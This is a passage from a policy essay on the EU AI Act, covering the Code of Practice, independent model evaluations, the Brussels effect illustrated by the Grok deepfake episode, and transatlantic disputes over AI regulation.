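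Signing the Code gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The recitals of the AI Omnibus state that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity, although a provider can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU through a formal legal act, which closes one possible way of extending the Code to companies that have not signed it.

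Under the safety chapter, a company must deal with unacceptable risks and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, submit a report on the model before release. The Code also requires companies to write safety policies and show them to the AI Office, but it largely lets them define which risks are acceptable. On the podcast, Trager had criticised AI companies' voluntary safety policies for similar vagueness and suggested that governments define the danger levels and the precautions required at each. Cofone's description of companies setting their own standards also fits general-purpose models, with the important difference that a regulator receives the paperwork early.

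Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these companies, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of many systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For these systems, its officials can inspect offices in the EU, bring in independent auditors and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. Using these powers could clarify the vague duties, because each decision would show companies what the Commission considers inadequate. The AI Office would need enough technical staff to do this, and the amendment's recitals call for the Commission to provide them.

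### Who checks the most capable models?

Two Just Security articles from autumn 2026 cover outside checks on AI companies. Suzanne Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) is about what independent oversight of the most advanced AI must get right. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Evelyn Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations of its models will create meaningful oversight. Neither title mentions the EU, but the Code of Practice has rules on the same subject.

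According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal workings and a version with fewer safety restrictions. An evaluator who tests only the finished product may see it refuse dangerous requests without learning what it could do if someone removed the safeguards.

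The rule has two exceptions. A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. Both are understandable, because repeating tests wastes money and few people have the necessary skills. But the company is the first to decide whether an exception applies, and it has an interest in deciding that one does.

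Anthropic, the company Aswad writes about, signed the Code, so these rules apply to it. Meta did not sign it. Article 55 still requires Meta to test any model that poses systemic risk, but not to bring in independent testers. But under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate either company's models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

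## Whether the Act helps or hinders AI governance across the Atlantic

Most of the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and Meta, are American, so the Commission's new powers apply largely to foreign companies. People who debate the consequences tend to conflate three claims: that the AI Act slows innovation in Europe, that the rest of the world ends up following its rules, and that it makes agreement with the United States harder.

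Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised two concerns at a hearing described in the institute's *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*. He warned that "overzealous European regulation" could burden American companies through the Brussels effect, and that the United States would lose its lead in AI if it adopted similar policies. The first concern weakens the second, because if the Brussels effect already makes American companies follow EU rules, copying those rules at home would cost them little extra.

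### Innovation in Europe

Keegan McBride's *Regulation is Not Enough* (June 2023) makes the most general argument in Just Security that rules hold companies back. McBride starts from the premise that geopolitical power goes to whoever builds and uses the best AI, and that private companies do most of the building. McBride argues that concerns about privacy and harm "may put western companies at a disadvantage", while authoritarian governments can collect sensitive personal and biometric data without such concerns. The article concludes that democracies must win the race for AI as well as regulate it.

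McBride never mentions the AI Act, and this does not amount to an argument against it. The article discusses the EU only for its pursuit of "digital sovereignty", meaning more control over its own data and technology, and for GAIA-X, a European data infrastructure project that had already suffered significant setbacks. McBride also compares democracies with authoritarian states, which can't explain why Europe is behind the United States, another democracy. And an advantage in collecting biometric data helps most with surveillance, which the Act's bans are meant to restrict.

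McBride's later article with Matthew Mittelsteadt, *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race* (September 2024), is about American export controls on China. It does not discuss the EU, so its case against restricting exports is not evidence of what either author thinks of European product rules.

Brianna Rosen's *The AI Presidency* (December 2024) includes evidence that critics of the Act could use. The EU and the United Kingdom together attracted $9.5 billion of AI investment in the previous year, compared with about $66 billion in the United States. Meta and X had also refused to release some AI products in Europe because of strict regulations.

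The investment gap is poor evidence against the Act. The money was invested before the Act entered into force in August 2024, although some investors may have anticipated it. The figure for Europe also includes the United Kingdom, which had left the EU and would not be subject to the Act. Rosen uses the gap to show that Europe has little influence, but does not blame the gap on regulation. The withheld products are stronger evidence, because customers lost something specific. But Rosen does not say which regulations kept them out, and EU data protection law applied to the companies that withheld them long before the AI Act did.

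Outside Just Security, the U.S. Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts fear the Act creates barriers for companies. Brookings' *The global AI race* cites research that complying with the EU's data protection law cut profits by 8%, and an estimate that complying with the AI Act would cost €400,000. The 8% figure is a reason to take the complaint seriously, especially for small firms, but it can't be applied directly to the AI Act. Data protection law applies to nearly every company with customers, while the AI Act puts almost no duties on most systems. Any figure for the Act's high-risk duties is also a forecast, since those duties have yet to begin.

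Defenders of regulation have given two different replies. On a February 2025 episode of the Just Security podcast, Rosen called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one and said that safety "unlocks innovation". This is plausible if, for example, hospitals are more willing to buy properly tested diagnostic tools. But Rosen offered no evidence for it and conceded that it would be hard to achieve in the political climate of the time.

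Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, gave a blunter answer in *Q&A with Marietje Schaake on the Tech Coup and Trump* (February 2025). She wants political leaders to admit that regulation must sometimes curb innovation, because civil liberties, national security and the rule of law matter more. The interview does not mention that she was then helping to implement the Act. According to EU Scream (2024), a podcast on European politics, she was one of four chairs leading work on the Code of Practice.

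Schaake's reply is the stronger of the two because it holds even if the Act turns out to be expensive, but it depends on the rules protecting someone. A duty that produces only paperwork adds expense without protecting anyone, and EU lawmakers accepted a version of that complaint when they postponed the high-risk duties in the AI Omnibus.

Rosen also said that Europe sees its niche in adopting AI more than in building the largest models. If so, a better test of the Act than counting European rivals to OpenAI would be whether European employers, schools and banks take up AI more slowly than similar institutions elsewhere once the high-risk duties begin.

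### The Brussels effect

EU rules can spread in two ways. A company may decide that one compliant product for the whole world is cheaper than several versions, or another government may copy the law.

In Just Security's most direct statement on the subject, Rosen argued in December 2024 that the Brussels effect of EU AI legislation had already shrunk, because Europe had less capital, talent and computing power than the United States and because companies were keeping products out. Only the last reason bears directly on how the Brussels effect works. The EU's power over foreign companies comes from its customers, and a market can be worth entering even if it has no AI industry of its own. But a company that can cheaply withhold or alter a product in Europe has little reason to change it everywhere else.

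In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the platform X, began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people who had not consented, some of them children. Cyrus Hodes describes the reaction in *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (March 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, British and French authorities investigated, the Commission ordered X to preserve documents, and 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools under the AI Act. xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal. Hodes saw this as a company doing the minimum "country by country".

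Ignacio Cofone had explained a month earlier, in *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* (February 2026), that such blocking fails because users can disguise their location, and because someone abroad can make a fake image of a British woman and have it circulating in Britain within minutes. Cofone wanted X to apply its limits worldwide.

Neither author mentions the Brussels effect, but xAI's response is the opposite of what it predicts. The case is weaker as evidence about the AI Act in particular, because the Act did not yet ban such tools. It also concerns something unusually easy to vary by country. A company can easily switch a prompt filter on in France and off in Texas, whereas training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive.

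The Act's rules for general-purpose models should therefore have more effect outside Europe than its limits on what a chatbot may produce. If a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe, and fixes what it finds, American users get the safer model too. Anyone in the world can read the summary of training data that Article 53 requires. Several American companies have signed the Code of Practice, which fits this account, although signing does not show how much they changed their practices.

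Cofone doubts that comprehensive AI laws will be the main way AI is regulated. The AI Act, Cofone says, attaches its duties to particular uses, while Grok's problem was an ability that any user could trigger with a simple prompt. Britain could act faster under its existing online safety law because people already agreed that child sexual abuse material is harmful. Cofone expects more enforcement of this kind, with broad AI frameworks following slowly.

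The AI Omnibus's ban on these images has since complicated that forecast. Lawmakers added a specific prohibition to a comprehensive law within a year of the scandal, though that is still a long time for the people in the pictures. The ban supports Cofone's view that agreement about the harm determines how fast lawmakers act, and suggests that they can amend a general AI law when such agreement exists.

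The evidence that other governments copy the Act is mixed. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, according to News Ghana's *Africa Must Coordinate or Risk Becoming an AI Rule-Taker*, but Japan adopted a plan, Singapore a governance framework for AI agents, and the United Kingdom a strategy. Europe is therefore not alone in legislating, but the timing of South Korea's law does not show where its ideas came from.

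Colorado passed a law in 2024 against AI discrimination in employment, housing and healthcare, areas that overlap with the EU's list of high-risk uses. In *Key Trends that Will Shape Tech Policy in 2026*, a collection of forecasts that Just Security published in January 2026, the constitutional scholar David Rubenstein reports that Colorado's governor and attorney general backed an industry effort to gut the law. The legislature postponed it to mid-2026. Rubenstein thinks comprehensive AI laws are losing momentum in the American states, which are turning to narrower laws on matters such as chatbots and price-setting algorithms. He does not discuss Europe, but the trend seems to make it less likely that the states will adopt the EU's model where Congress has not.

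Similar rules can also have a common origin. In *The Perils and Promise of AI Regulation* (July 2023), Faiza Patel and Ivey Dyson compared the draft Act with American proposals and found risk assessments and transparency in both, but did not claim that either side had copied the other. The possibility of a common origin also makes it hard to test Molnar's reverse Brussels effect, in which weak EU rules encourage weak American ones.

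Governments can spread their rules through money as well as law. In *Europe's New Rules, Everyone Else's Problem*, Emrys Schoemaker argues that the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026 could become a global standard through European funding and technical assistance to poorer countries. Mittelsteadt and McBride want the United States to adapt American-built AI to neglected languages and to lead on international standards so that this AI spreads more easily. Rosen describes China exporting its standards in the surveillance systems and public-sector AI tools it sells. A government choosing among these suppliers may care less about the AI Act than about who pays for the data centre.

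### Agreement with the United States

Rosen again put this claim most strongly. Just before Donald Trump returned to office, he wrote that the United States was "on a collision course" with its transatlantic partners over technology. The EU was promoting its own standards through the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. X faced fines of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, and JD Vance, the incoming vice president, had threatened to halt American funding for NATO if the EU imposed them. Rosen thought China would gain from the split.

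However, the fines that provoked Vance were imposed under the Digital Services Act. Schaake similarly cites Mark Zuckerberg asking Trump to treat EU competition fines as a trade barrier. The Global Disinformation Index, which campaigns on disinformation and so has a stake in the matter, describes American visa bans on researchers as part of a pressure campaign over EU digital rules. These examples show that Washington will retaliate against European technology law, but they show much less about the AI Act. Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* does report that American companies are pressing European regulators over both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

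The disagreement also predates the second Trump administration. In September 2023, Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* reported that American lawmakers, congressional aides and experts found the European approach too hasty and too narrow. Patel and Dyson had set out the differences in detail that summer.

| Issue | EU drafts in mid-2023 | American proposals in mid-2023 |
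|---|---|---|
| Bans | Some uses banned, with disputes over which | Lawmakers reluctant to ban any use |
| Checks before release | Compulsory for high-risk systems | Voluntary guidance and bills that had not passed |
| Regulator | National authorities able to order systems off the market | No agreement on whether to create one |
| Liability | Fines, and a proposal to make claims for damages easier | Existing civil rights and consumer law |

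Patel and Dyson judged a possible American law mainly by whether it provided independent supervision. Senator John Thune was reportedly drafting a bill that would have companies test and certify their own most sensitive systems. Patel and Dyson wrote that self-certification without robust oversight "would fall far short of the European model". Many providers also assess themselves under the final AI Act, so the difference lies in what an authority can do afterwards. An American scheme with similar inspection powers might have been close enough to the European one for each side to accept some of the other's tests.

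That possibility faded at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to join a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI supported by 60 other countries, including China and India, according to *Key Takeaways from the Paris AI Action Summit*, Just Security's podcast page for the event. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Vance's warning at the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* describes his speech as a declaration that the United States would go its own way.

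On the way home from Paris, Rosen said that safety had become a politicised word and that people now talked about security instead. The podcast quotes Vance as dismissing "hand wringing about security", but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Vance said "safety" in the speech, which supports Rosen's point.

The summit is evidence against blaming the Act for the split. The declaration was a statement of principles with none of the Act's duties or fines, and the United States still refused to sign it. The United Kingdom, where the Act is not law, also refused. Rosen noted that France and the EU had come to Paris promising to loosen some rules, but this did not bring the Americans any closer to agreement. Vance's complaints suggest that European regulation gives the US administration a useful argument, but its wish for American dominance in AI would probably have led it to refuse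 anyway.

Schaake puts the responsibility on Washington, arguing that without American leadership, which should begin with rules at home, global efforts will be weaker and easier for undemocratic governments to shape. The signatures in Paris give this some support, since China signed the declaration and the United States did not. Europe also has less scale when it acts without the United States, and Schaake counts scale among the lessons of EU regulation because the largest technology companies are worth more than many countries produce in a year.

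Hodes proposes that governments cooperate without a shared law. National AI safety institutes would exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI system causes harm across borders, and governments would sign agreements obliging each other to respond as far as their own laws allow. Article 78(5) of the AI Act already lets European regulators share incident information with American counterparts, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute warns, however, that gaps in the Act's reporting duty could leave serious incidents unreported, so regulators would have no information about them to share.

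### Washington and Brussels in 2026

In early 2026, Euronews (2026) expected the American administration to watch new EU technology laws closely and warned that it might retaliate against other parts of the European economy. In *Digital sovereignty*, a report for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Burwell and Propp (2026) expected the tension to persist.

Brussels has responded by easing some AI rules while trying to depend less on American technology. Kian Vesteinsson and Grant Baker of Freedom House, which monitors political freedom, write in *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* (March 2026) that the EU's commitment to digital sovereignty has grown "more dogged" amid tension with the Trump administration. Their article is mainly about censorship and surveillance in authoritarian states and does not discuss the AI Act. They doubt that any country can control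 the whole supply chain. Taiwanese companies make 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has 90% of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers need.

The Tech Sovereignty Package turned that commitment into proposals for public purchasing. Schoemaker says it uses "sovereignty tiers" to steer sensitive government data towards trusted suppliers, with much of the emphasis on a supplier's nationality. This could cause more friction with Washington than the AI Act does, because a rule that favours European suppliers is much easier to describe as protectionism than one that puts the same duties on French and American companies.

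The argument in Washington has largely been about whether states may regulate AI. Joshua Geltzer, a former White House lawyer, explains in *Key Trends* that Congress twice declined in 2025 to block state AI laws. Trump then signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to find ways to challenge those laws and the White House to draft a single federal framework. After the 2026 summit at Évian, where leaders discussed who should govern AI, Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* was still calling for a national law. Without one, European negotiators have no American equivalent of the Act to align their own rules with.

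If the Commission uses its new power to fine a large American model provider, Washington's reaction will be better evidence of how the AI Act affects transatlantic relations than the quarrels over X and Meta's competition fines have been.
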